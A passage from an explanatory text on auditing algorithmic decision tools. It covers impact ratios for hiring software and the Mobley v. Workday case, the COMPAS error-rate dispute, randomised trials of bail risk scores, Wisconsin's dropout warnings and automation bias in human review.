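A lender with a 30% threshold could compare applicants at 29% and 31%, using their payments on debts they already had. If the refused applicants began to miss more of those payments than the accepted ones, refusal was probably harming them. The comparison would not show how refusal affected people far from the threshold, such as Dana at 38%. It would fail if loan officers could adjust an application to get a favoured customer approved.

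#### Using expiry dates

Expiry dates allow a similar comparison without an experiment. Dobbie and colleagues report that most negative entries stay on credit reports for three years in Sweden, six in Britain and Canada and fifteen in Brazil. A researcher can follow people as their entries expire and compare them with people whose entries expire later. Payments on existing debts are again the best outcome to measure, because people who can borrow more also have more loans to default on.

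The method works best when entries expire at different times for different people. In 2012 Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people at once, 21% of its adults. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2018) shows that deletion on this scale could raise or lower total borrowing, depending on the cost of lending to people with and without defaults and on each group's demand for credit. Lenders who can no longer tell the two groups apart may also treat people with clean records differently, so those people can no longer be used to estimate what would have happened without the deletion.

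## Auditing a hiring screener by its results

Employers reject most applicants before meeting them, and software now does much of the sorting. Outsiders usually can't see how the software works, but they can sometimes count who passes. A results audit compares the share of each group that passes. The auditor needs the tool's decisions and the applicants' demographic details, but not the formula.

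### What the software scores

A large employer may use several kinds of screening one after another. Each has its own target proxy for doing the job well.

| Screening method | How it works | Target proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout questions | The software rejects anyone who gives a disqualifying answer, such as having no driving licence | Meeting a listed requirement |
| Personality test | The software compares an applicant's answers with a profile of a good worker | Answering like people who stayed in the job or got good ratings |
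| Résumé ranking | A program, now often a language model like those behind chatbots, compares the résumé with the job posting | A close match between the two texts, or a likeness to past hires |
| Scored interview | A program asks set questions and rates the answers | The ratings that human assessors gave to similar answers |

A requirement can look objective and still be a poor proxy. *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues from Harvard Business School and Accenture, describes filters that reject people with a gap of more than six months in their work history. Such a filter removes people who were ill or caring for a relative, whatever their skills.

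Résumé ranking can favor applicants who describe their skills well over those who would do the job better. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes Candidate Skills Match, a feature sold by the software company Workday. It extracts skills from the job posting and the application, then reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A nurse who writes that she looked after patients on ventilators could get a worse match than one who copies "critical care" from the posting.

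### One personality test, many employers

Kyle Behm had left Vanderbilt University for treatment of bipolar disorder. When he was well enough to study again, he applied for a minimum-wage job at a Kroger supermarket, where a friend could recommend him. He didn't get an interview. O'Neil, who tells his story in *Weapons of Math Destruction*, writes that the personality test in the application had "red-lighted" him. The test came from Kronos, a workforce software company, and its questions resembled those on one he had taken in hospital. He applied to other companies that used the same test, and none offered him a job.

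Behm's father, a lawyer, notified seven companies that he planned to sue. He argued that the test was a medical examination, which the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids before a job offer. In 2017 Lowe's, one of the seven, agreed to change its online application to remove barriers for people with mental health disabilities.

If every employer had used a different test, a fault in one test might have kept Behm out of only one job. Suppose ten employers each pass 30% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, an applicant has a 2.8% chance of being rejected by all ten (0.7¹⁰). If they all use the same score and the same cut-off, all ten will reject the same 70% of applicants. Real employers fall between these two cases, because they often want similar qualities. An audit of any single employer would show the same pass rates either way, so it would miss the problem.

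Bommasani, Creel and colleagues studied this effect, which they call outcome homogenization, in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). Sharing a tool can also hurt employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that companies can make worse hires overall if they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each company's own judgement. If the shared algorithm overlooks a good candidate, every company misses that person, whereas one of them might have hired the candidate if they had judged separately.

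One advantage of a shared tool for applicants is that the vendor can fix a fault for all its customers at once.

### Calculating the impact ratio

Suppose a tool passes 60 of 200 applicants from group A and 36 of 180 from group B:

selection rate for group A = 60 / 200 = 30%

selection rate for group B = 36 / 180 = 20%

impact ratio = 20% / 30% = 0.67

Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Group B would have needed eight more passes to reach 0.8.

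The ratio can hide a large difference in rejection rates when most people pass. If a knockout question passes 95% of group A and 80% of group B, the ratio is 0.84, which meets the guideline, even though group B's applicants are four times as likely to be rejected.

An auditor should also calculate the ratio for the whole hiring process. If a knockout question, a résumé ranking and an interview each have a ratio of 0.85 against the same group, each meets the guideline, but the ratio for the three together is 0.61.

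#### Sample size

If the two groups in the first example had the same chance of passing, a gap of 10 points or more would occur by luck about once in 40 audits. So the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 95% range for the ratio is about 0.46 to 0.96.

With only 20 applicants in each group, 6 passes in group A and 4 in group B would also give a ratio of 0.67. One more pass in group B would raise it to 0.83. Even if both groups had the same chance of passing, their pass counts would differ by two or more over half the time.

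In a large sample, a ratio above 0.8 can still reflect a real disadvantage. If a tool passes 3,000 of 10,000 applicants from group A and 2,600 of 10,000 from group B, the ratio is 0.87. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance, and 400 more people from group B would have passed at group A's rate. An auditor should therefore report the counts and the margin of error along with the ratio.

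#### Intersecting groups

A tool can look acceptable by sex and by race while doing badly by people in one combination of the two. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply:

| Group | Passed |
|---|---|
| White men | 30 |
| White women | 30 |
| Black men | 22 |
| Black women | 34 |

Men pass at 26% and women at 32%, a ratio of 0.81. Black applicants pass at 28% and White applicants at 30%, a ratio of 0.93. But Black men pass at only 0.65 times the rate of Black women.

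Dividing applicants into more groups makes each group smaller, so some low ratios will occur by chance. An auditor who finds one should check whether it recurs with the next batch of applicants.

#### Missing demographic data

Many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose another 120 people applied to the employer in the first example without saying which group they belonged to, and 30 of them passed. If those 30 were all from group A and the 90 who failed were all from group B, group B's ratio would fall from 0.67 to 0.34. If the 30 were all from group B and the 90 were all from group A, group B would have the higher selection rate, and group A's ratio would be 0.66.

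These are extreme cases, but they show that missing answers could reverse the result. Auditors should report how many people they left out and how many of those people passed. They can then estimate those people's groups from other data, though the estimates will contain errors.

#### Whether the test predicts performance

Hiring by lottery would give an impact ratio close to 1 in a large sample, but it wouldn't identify who can do the job. To check that a score is useful, the employer has to compare it with people's later work. That is difficult if it hires only high scorers, because it has no results for anyone else. One way to get them is exploration, which means hiring some applicants it would otherwise reject.

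The evidence for some hiring methods is much stronger than for others. In a 2022 review of decades of research, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues estimated that ratings from structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions, have a correlation of 0.42 with job performance. Their estimate for tests of conscientiousness, usually the most useful personality trait for an employer, was 0.19.

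A low ratio doesn't prove that a test is bad either. A test of lifting heavy boxes will probably pass fewer women than men, but it may still be justified if the job is lifting heavy boxes.

### How language models treat names

Researchers can audit a language model without real applicants by sending it identical résumés under different names. These audits have produced conflicting results.

In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that measure how closely two texts match. The models favoured names associated with White people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in only 11%. An, Huang and colleagues got a different result for sex in 2025, when they had five chatbot models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, while Black men scored lower than White men. The differences could change an applicant's chance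 of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

Rozado (also 2025) had 22 models choose between two candidates, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the names. The models picked the woman about 57% of the time. They also picked whichever candidate came first in the prompt about 63% of the time, so order mattered more than sex. An employer can cancel out the order effect by running every comparison both ways.

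Small changes to the instructions can also bias a model's choices. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings*, another 2025 paper, Karvonen and Marks gave models details such as a company's name, its culture and how few candidates it wanted to interview. Models that had shown little bias in simpler tests then favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, with gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably remove the gaps.

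These experiments gave different models different tasks, which may explain much of the difference in their results. They don't support a general claim that language models favour one group. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. An employer therefore has to test its own model with its own instructions and job postings, and repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model.

#### Models that prefer their own writing

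Many applicants now use a language model to write their résumés. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* that models tend to prefer résumés they wrote to equally good ones written by people. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. For example, if 20% of those who wrote their own made the shortlist, 25% to 32% of those who used the employer's model would.

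An audit by race and sex would miss this advantage unless some groups used that model more than others. Employers can check for it by having the model rewrite a sample of old résumés without adding facts, then comparing the scores of the two versions. The researchers more than halved the bias with simple changes, so employers can reduce it too.

### Field trials of automated interviews

Randomised trials can show whether a tool finds better workers, which impact ratios can't. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment company randomly assigned them to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decision in every case.

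Applicants interviewed by the AI agent were 12% more likely to get a job offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days. Among those who had a choice, 78% chose the AI interviewer.

The trial is strong evidence that software can collect better information from applicants than busy recruiters do. It doesn't show that software should make hiring decisions, because recruiters still made them. One month is also a short time to judge a worker.

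In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that helped decide which applicants advanced. About 37,000 applicants for junior software jobs went through either ordinary résumé screening or a process that began with an AI-led interview. People from both groups then took the same final interview, and the interviewers didn't know which process each person had been through. About 53% of those from the AI process passed, compared with 29% of the others.

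The AI process also tended to select younger people with less experience. A process that improves hiring on average can therefore disadvantage older applicants, and an employer that ran such a trial would still need to calculate impact ratios by age.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, made the impact ratio a legal requirement. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an employer's main duties are to get an independent audit of its automated hiring tools every year, publish the results and tell candidates that it uses such tools.

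The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Auditors calculate a selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divide it by the rate of the most selected group. They must also examine combinations of sex and race. The law doesn't require ratios by age or disability, so an audit under it would not have covered Behm's complaint.

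If a tool gives scores instead of passing or failing people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The employer interviews the ten highest scorers, eight from group A and two from group B. The published ratio of the groups' above-median shares would be 1, but the ratio of their interview rates would be 0.25.

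The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure may help someone who sues under other laws. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, which leaves employers room to decide that theirs aren't covered.

Few employers appear to have published audits or notices to candidates in the law's early months. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audits and 13 notices. An employer that posted neither didn't necessarily break the law, because outsiders can't tell which employers use a tool the law covers.

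State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli examined the city's enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the state's auditors found 17 possible violations among the same companies, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The Comptroller also faulted the way DCWP handled complaints, which applicants have no reason to file if they don't know that a tool screened them. DCWP struggled to identify violations by employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a summary of the findings reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

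Enforcement may now become stricter. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects DCWP to be more aggressive under Commissioner Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, and with more money and staff. That forecast concerns the agency's work in general, so it isn't evidence that employers have begun to comply with the hiring law.

### Mobley v. Workday

A closely watched American lawsuit over hiring software also depends on whether anyone can measure a difference in results. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and that every application failed. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

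Mobley's résumé shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. A program could therefore infer his race, sex and approximate age even if he listed none of them. He also alleges that some employers made him take Workday-branded personality tests on which people with depression are likely to do worse.

The number of rejections proves little by itself. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about 8 for every 100 applications. Someone with a 2% chance of an offer from each application would have about a 13% chance of getting none from 100. With so many applicants, long runs of rejection will be common even if the software is fair.

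#### Whether a software company can be liable

In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday replied that it only sells software and that discrimination law does not cover it. Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal law defines "employer" to include an employer's agent, and Lin held that a company can be an agent if employers hand it a traditional task such as rejecting applicants, whether software or a person does the task.

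Lin gave the example of a vendor that designs a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the knowledge of the employers using it. If the vendor were exempt, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, because the employers would have no intent to discriminate. But a vendor is not an agent under this theory if its software only applies an employer's own criteria, as a spreadsheet would.

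The later rulings decided who may sue and on what grounds:

| Date | What Judge Lin decided |
|---|---|
| July 12, 2024 | Let disparate impact claims proceed on the agent theory, but not claims that Workday meant to discriminate |
| May 16, 2025 | Gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group claim by applicants aged 40 and over |
| July 28, 2025 | Kept applicants screened by HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024, in the age claim for now |
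| March 6, 2026 | Held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law |
| June 22, 2026 | Let claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim proceed |

The 2025 approval, called preliminary certification, let the plaintiffs notify other applicants, who could then choose to join. It covers people who have applied since September 24, 2020, were scored, sorted, ranked or screened by Workday's AI, and did not get a recommendation. In Lin's view, they all share the question of whether the AI disadvantages people over 40, even if their qualifications differ. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reports the later ruling on HiredScore.

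The March 2026 ruling is the one most open to challenge. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, according to HR Dive (2026). Lin followed an earlier decision from the California court. According to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026), Lin refused Workday's request to appeal immediately because an appeal would not end the case sooner. Workday can raise the point again after a final judgment.

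The June ruling involves inputs that can act as proxies for illness. Jill Hughes, one of the plaintiffs, alleges that hiring software can pick up signs of poor health, such as medical leave or patterns of treatment and recovery (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Lin allowed that claim but dismissed another plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the court had not given permission to add it.

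#### Workday's defence

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring their claims as a class action, which could cover millions of people. On November 10, Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. The company also says that each employer chooses which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the great majority of the 15,000.

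Workday also points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This makes the rejections weaker evidence against the features, but it doesn't show that the features are fair. Most applications fail at every employer, so a difference between age groups could be large without changing what a typical applicant experiences.

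Workday's strongest argument may be that no one has done an age audit. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over does not include it. In 2025, when the parties were discussing how to find people to notify, Lin suggested that graduation years and work histories can indicate age. An auditor could partly fill the gap by using the same information to estimate selection rates for older and younger applicants. The best approach would be to compare the same employers before and after they switched on a feature. If older applicants' impact ratio fell afterwards while the jobs and the mix of applicants stayed similar, the feature would be the likely cause.

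Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. If the age group is broken up, its members would have to sue individually, and no single applicant's record is large enough to calculate an impact ratio.

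## Comparing a score's errors and its benefits with human judgement

An impact ratio shows only how often each group passes. An auditor who also knows what people went on to do can compare how often the score was wrong about each group, but the result depends on which errors the auditor counts. The best-known dispute over which errors to count concerns COMPAS. Even if a court settles that dispute, it still has to find out whether judges make better decisions when they see a score.

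### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. The tool's errors differed by race:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk rating (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk rating (miss rate) | 28% | 48% |

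Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that its ratings predicted reoffending equally well for Black and White people. ProPublica had itself reported that about 60% of the people rated higher risk in each group reoffended. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel analysed the same data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race.

ProPublica and Northpointe had both calculated correctly, but they used different measures. ProPublica calculated the false positive rate, which is the share of people who did not reoffend that COMPAS had flagged. Northpointe calculated precision, the share of flagged people who reoffended. A judge can use precision to decide how seriously to take a high rating. For defendants who would not reoffend, the false positive rate is the chance of getting a high rating anyway.

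*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's data mistakenly included too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this barely changes the false positive rates, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend. But precision would fall from about 60% to about 51% if the surplus reoffenders had ratings like those of the other reoffenders, so nearly half of COMPAS's higher-risk ratings would be false alarms.

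### Why a score can't pass both tests

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that the two tests conflict whenever groups reoffend at different rates. Her formula connects the measures:

false positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − p) / p × (1 − m)

Here *b* is the group's base rate, *p* is precision and *m* is the share of reoffenders that the score misses. The formula follows from counting people. Suppose a score has 60% precision and misses 40% of reoffenders in both groups, but half of group A reoffend and only 30% of group B do:

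| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 700 = 17% |

Nobody designed the score to treat group A worse. The precision, the miss rate and the base rates together determine the false positive rates. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or every flag is correct.

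Base rates explain only part of the gap in Broward County, however. If precision is 60% for both groups, ProPublica's error rates imply that about 48% of Black defendants and 40% of White defendants in its data reoffended. If COMPAS had missed 40% of reoffenders in each group, its false positive rates would have been about 37% for Black defendants and 27% for White defendants. The real gap was wider because COMPAS missed a much smaller share of Black reoffenders than of White ones. This often happens when a court applies one threshold to two groups and a larger share of one group has high scores.

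#### What the court has to choose

The court could keep one threshold and accept unequal false positive rates. Two people with the same estimated risk would then get the same treatment, but a larger share of the harmless people in group A would be wrongly classified as high risk.

It could instead raise the threshold for group A until that group's false positive rate also fell to 17%. If this raised precision in group A to 70%, the score would wrongly flag 86 people instead of 200, but it would catch 200 reoffenders instead of 300. The higher threshold would also let some people in group A go free at a level of risk that would get someone in group B detained. In the United States, separate thresholds by race would almost certainly face a constitutional challenge. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites the practical objection that judges who disagree with the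 values built into a score may ignore it.

How much the choice matters depends on what happens to the people flagged. If they get a text message about their next court date, a false alarm does almost no harm, and the court can reasonably aim to catch as many people as possible. If they spend a month in jail, the false positive rate deserves far more weight. A court can also look for better inputs, which could reduce errors in both groups. None of these choices would correct the distortions that come from using rearrest to measure reoffending.

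### Lay people and a two-input formula

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with people recruited online who had no particular expertise in criminal justice. The participants read short descriptions of Broward County defendants, including age, sex and criminal record, and predicted who would reoffend within two years. On average, participants were right a little over 60% of the time. Taking the majority view of a group raised this to 67%, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula using only age and the number of previous convictions also reached about 67%.

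equivant, as Northpointe is now called, objected that the researchers had overstated the number of inputs COMPAS uses, but that doesn't change how often its predictions were right.

Unlike judges, the participants also had the advantage of learning after each answer whether it was correct. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* and found that people did worse than algorithms when they got no feedback and when few of the defendants reoffended. The original experiment is therefore better evidence for short formulas than for untrained human judgement.

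None of these accuracy figures is impressive. In the corrected Broward County data, 36.2% of people reoffended, so a rule that flagged nobody would be right about 64% of the time.

### Judges who override the score

Courts usually give a score to a judge rather than let it decide a case. The judge can disagree with it, perhaps because of something the score leaves out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether such disagreements improved bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city.

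The economists compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Releasing more people usually leads to more missed court dates and new arrests, so comparing misconduct rates alone would be unfair to lenient judges. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, the economists estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80 with the lowest scores. Some of those 80 had stayed in jail, so the economists estimated how they would have behaved if released by comparing strict and lenient judges, much as the New York bail study did.

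Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The successful judges were similar to the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the information in the algorithm in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. Less successful judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the successful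 judges attached more to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay.

Overrides can also create a racial gap that the score does not have. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) studied Kentucky, which began recommending release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges overrode that recommendation more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar White defendants, a disparity that an audit of the scores alone would miss.

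Public pressure does not seem to make judges better at using scores. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the election. The judges soon returned to their usual habits, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

### Trials of risk scores in court

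Researchers have also tested scores by randomly choosing the cases in which judges see them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that its researchers believe was the first such trial of an algorithmic risk score in a real criminal court.

The trial used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. The PSA uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new offence, each from 1 to 6, and flags people with a higher risk of violence. A local set of rules then turns the ratings into a recommendation about bail.

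#### Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials called commissioners saw the PSA in a randomly chosen half of hearings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which show that the score changed decisions. Among people rated 5 for the risk of a new offence, for example, 45% were released without having to pay when commissioners saw the score, compared with 58% when they didn't.

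But the researchers found no significant effect on new offences, which occurred in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. They also found no significant effect on violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

They suggest two explanations. The first is that the PSA did not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. The second is that cash bail rarely changed people's behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would offend or miss court if released without bail but not if required to pay. If that share also holds for people rated 5, imposing bail on 13 more of every 100 would prevent misconduct by fewer than one of them. Even a much more accurate score could achieve little if bail has so little effect.

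*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used interim data on 1,891 first arrests to test whether the PSA made decisions more accurate. It counted a decision as correct if the court imposed cash bail on someone who would otherwise have offended or missed court, or released someone who then did neither. Seeing the PSA did not significantly improve accuracy. Following its recommendations automatically would have been worse than leaving decisions to people, mainly because more people would have been given bail they didn't need. Replacing people with a large language model also gave worse results.

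An algorithm can rank people better than a judge does and still make worse decisions if its threshold is too strict. This could explain why the PSA result seems to contradict the finding that an algorithm beat 90% of judges. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while Dane County's decision-makers imposed it in 25% when they didn't see the score.

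#### Utah

The newest trial covers 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges made their first bail decision from a paper file, without a hearing, so the researchers could read almost everything the judges had seen. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Utah's judges were harsher than the PSA, the reverse of the pattern in Dane County. They released 18% of people without cash bail when they did not have the score, and 24% when they did.

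Weighting the study's rearrest figures by the number of cases gives a two-year rate of about 16% without the score and 17% with it. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. These estimates imply that for every 1,000 people arrested, using the score spared 53 from cash bail and led to about 8 more rearrests, though the true change in rearrests could range from about 6 fewer to 23 more.

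Whether that is an improvement depends on how the court weighs the two harms. On the central estimate, the score was worth using if imposing cash bail on someone does more than about a sixth of the harm of a rearrest. Imai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more thorough method. The more harm they assume cash bail does, the more often their analysis favours giving judges the PSA.

They also argue that courts should predict what would happen under each possible decision, and they propose "triage scores" that take this into account. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% risk of a new offence if released without bail. Bail would cut the first one's risk to 10% and leave the second one's at 40%. A risk score rates them the same, although bail is useful only for the first. The researchers have not yet built a triage score for courts, and doing so would require reliable evidence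 of how bail affects different people.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Schools have the same problem when they use a score to decide who gets help. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin used its Dropout Early Warning System to estimate each middle school pupil's chance of graduating on time. Perdomo and colleagues followed about 215,000 eighth-graders to see who graduated on time.

The system ranked pupils fairly well, with a C statistic of 0.80. Its probabilities were too pessimistic, but schools mainly needed to know whom to help first, which depends more on the ranking than on the exact probabilities.

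The order was less reliable across racial groups. About 80% of White pupils who scored around 35 out of 100 graduated on time, while non-White pupils with the same graduation rate scored around 60. The scores were therefore closer to the actual graduation rate for non-White pupils, but a school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have helped White pupils ahead of non-White pupils who were just as likely to drop out. The same thing happened to pupils with disabilities and pupils from poorer families.

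Comparing pupils on either side of the high-risk cut-off gave no reliable evidence that the warnings raised graduation rates. The result at the lower cut-off, between low and moderate risk, was just as inconclusive, with an estimated gain of about 2 percentage points and a 95% interval from −3 to 7. Perdomo and colleagues also cite a two-year trial of a similar warning system in 41 schools, with much the same findings as the trial in 73 schools.

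#### How much the school alone could predict

The researchers then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about the school and district, such as size, spending, average test scores and local incomes. They tested both on about 40,000 other pupils and looked at the 11% each model rated most at risk, matching the share that Wisconsin labelled high risk.

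| | All data | School and district data only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |

Perdomo and colleagues argue that the 7-point difference hardly matters. If tutoring raised every pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, helping 1,000 pupils from either group would produce 50 more graduates. The simpler method would also need less personal data, and it could be used to direct money to whole schools for smaller classes or better facilities. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts.

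That argument depends on tutoring helping both groups equally. If tutoring enabled one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise drop out to graduate, it would produce about 49 more graduates in the group chosen with individual data and 40 in the group chosen by school. Targeting by school also misses struggling pupils in successful schools. In the test data, one pupil in ten was outside the high-risk group chosen by school but had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model. Perdomo and colleagues reply that those schools have fewer pupils in difficulty and more staff time for each of them. They also warn that the result may not apply in places less segregated by income than Wisconsin.

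The state stopped providing the scores on October 12, 2023. In a letter to school districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction said it was pausing the system to explore tools that would meet schools' current needs. It advised the districts to use local data in the meantime.

### Whether to score individuals at all

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues object to the whole practice of using machine learning to predict what individuals will do and basing decisions about them on those predictions. They argue that the same faults recur in very different uses. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. The recorded outcome may not match the target trait, and the people scored may differ from those in the training data. Many social outcomes are hard to predict. Technical fixes can't remove all the disparities between groups, people struggle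 to contest their scores, and some will game them. They conclude that developers should have to show that their system overcomes these faults before anyone treats it as legitimate.

Defenders of scores reply that human judgement has most of the same faults. Judges can be biased, they can't always explain their decisions, and two judges may treat the same defendant differently. The evidence on overrides supports this reply, and so does the New York bail study, in which an algorithm ranked defendants better than judges did. A court that abandons a score because it is imperfect may make worse decisions without it.

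This is a good argument against banning all such scores, but an organisation must still justify using one. It usually has more options than a complex score or an unaided judge. It could use a formula with two inputs, send every defendant a court reminder, or give extra money to the five schools with the most dropouts. It should compare the complex score with the best of these alternatives.

The reply also depends on better predictions producing better results, and in Dane County and Wisconsin nobody could show that they did. The objection is strongest where the organisation has no treatment known to work. It is weakest where someone must make the decision anyway and the score has been shown to improve it.

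### What human review needs to work

Many organisations answer criticism of a score by promising that a person makes the final decision. That helps only if the person can recognise a bad score and is willing to overrule it.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

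Judges in the PSA trials deferred less readily. In Dane County, seeing the recommendation reduced the share of cases in which judges disagreed with it only from 30% to 25%. In Utah, when the PSA recommended release without bail, judges who saw it released the person without bail in only about 28% of cases, compared with 20% for judges who didn't see it.

Recommendations can still have a large effect on close cases. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions in such cases by 30% to 40%. Albright attributes this to recommendations changing the consequences judges face for their decisions. For instance, a judge may receive less blame for a crime committed by a released defendant if the official advice was to release him. Reviewers who expect blame for overruling a score, but not for following it, have a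 similar reason to agree with it.

An organisation therefore has to test whether its reviewers trust the score too much or too little. It can slip in practice cases with deliberately wrong scores and count how many the reviewers catch. It can also have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the score, to see whether the score changes their minds and in which direction.

#### What an appeal can correct

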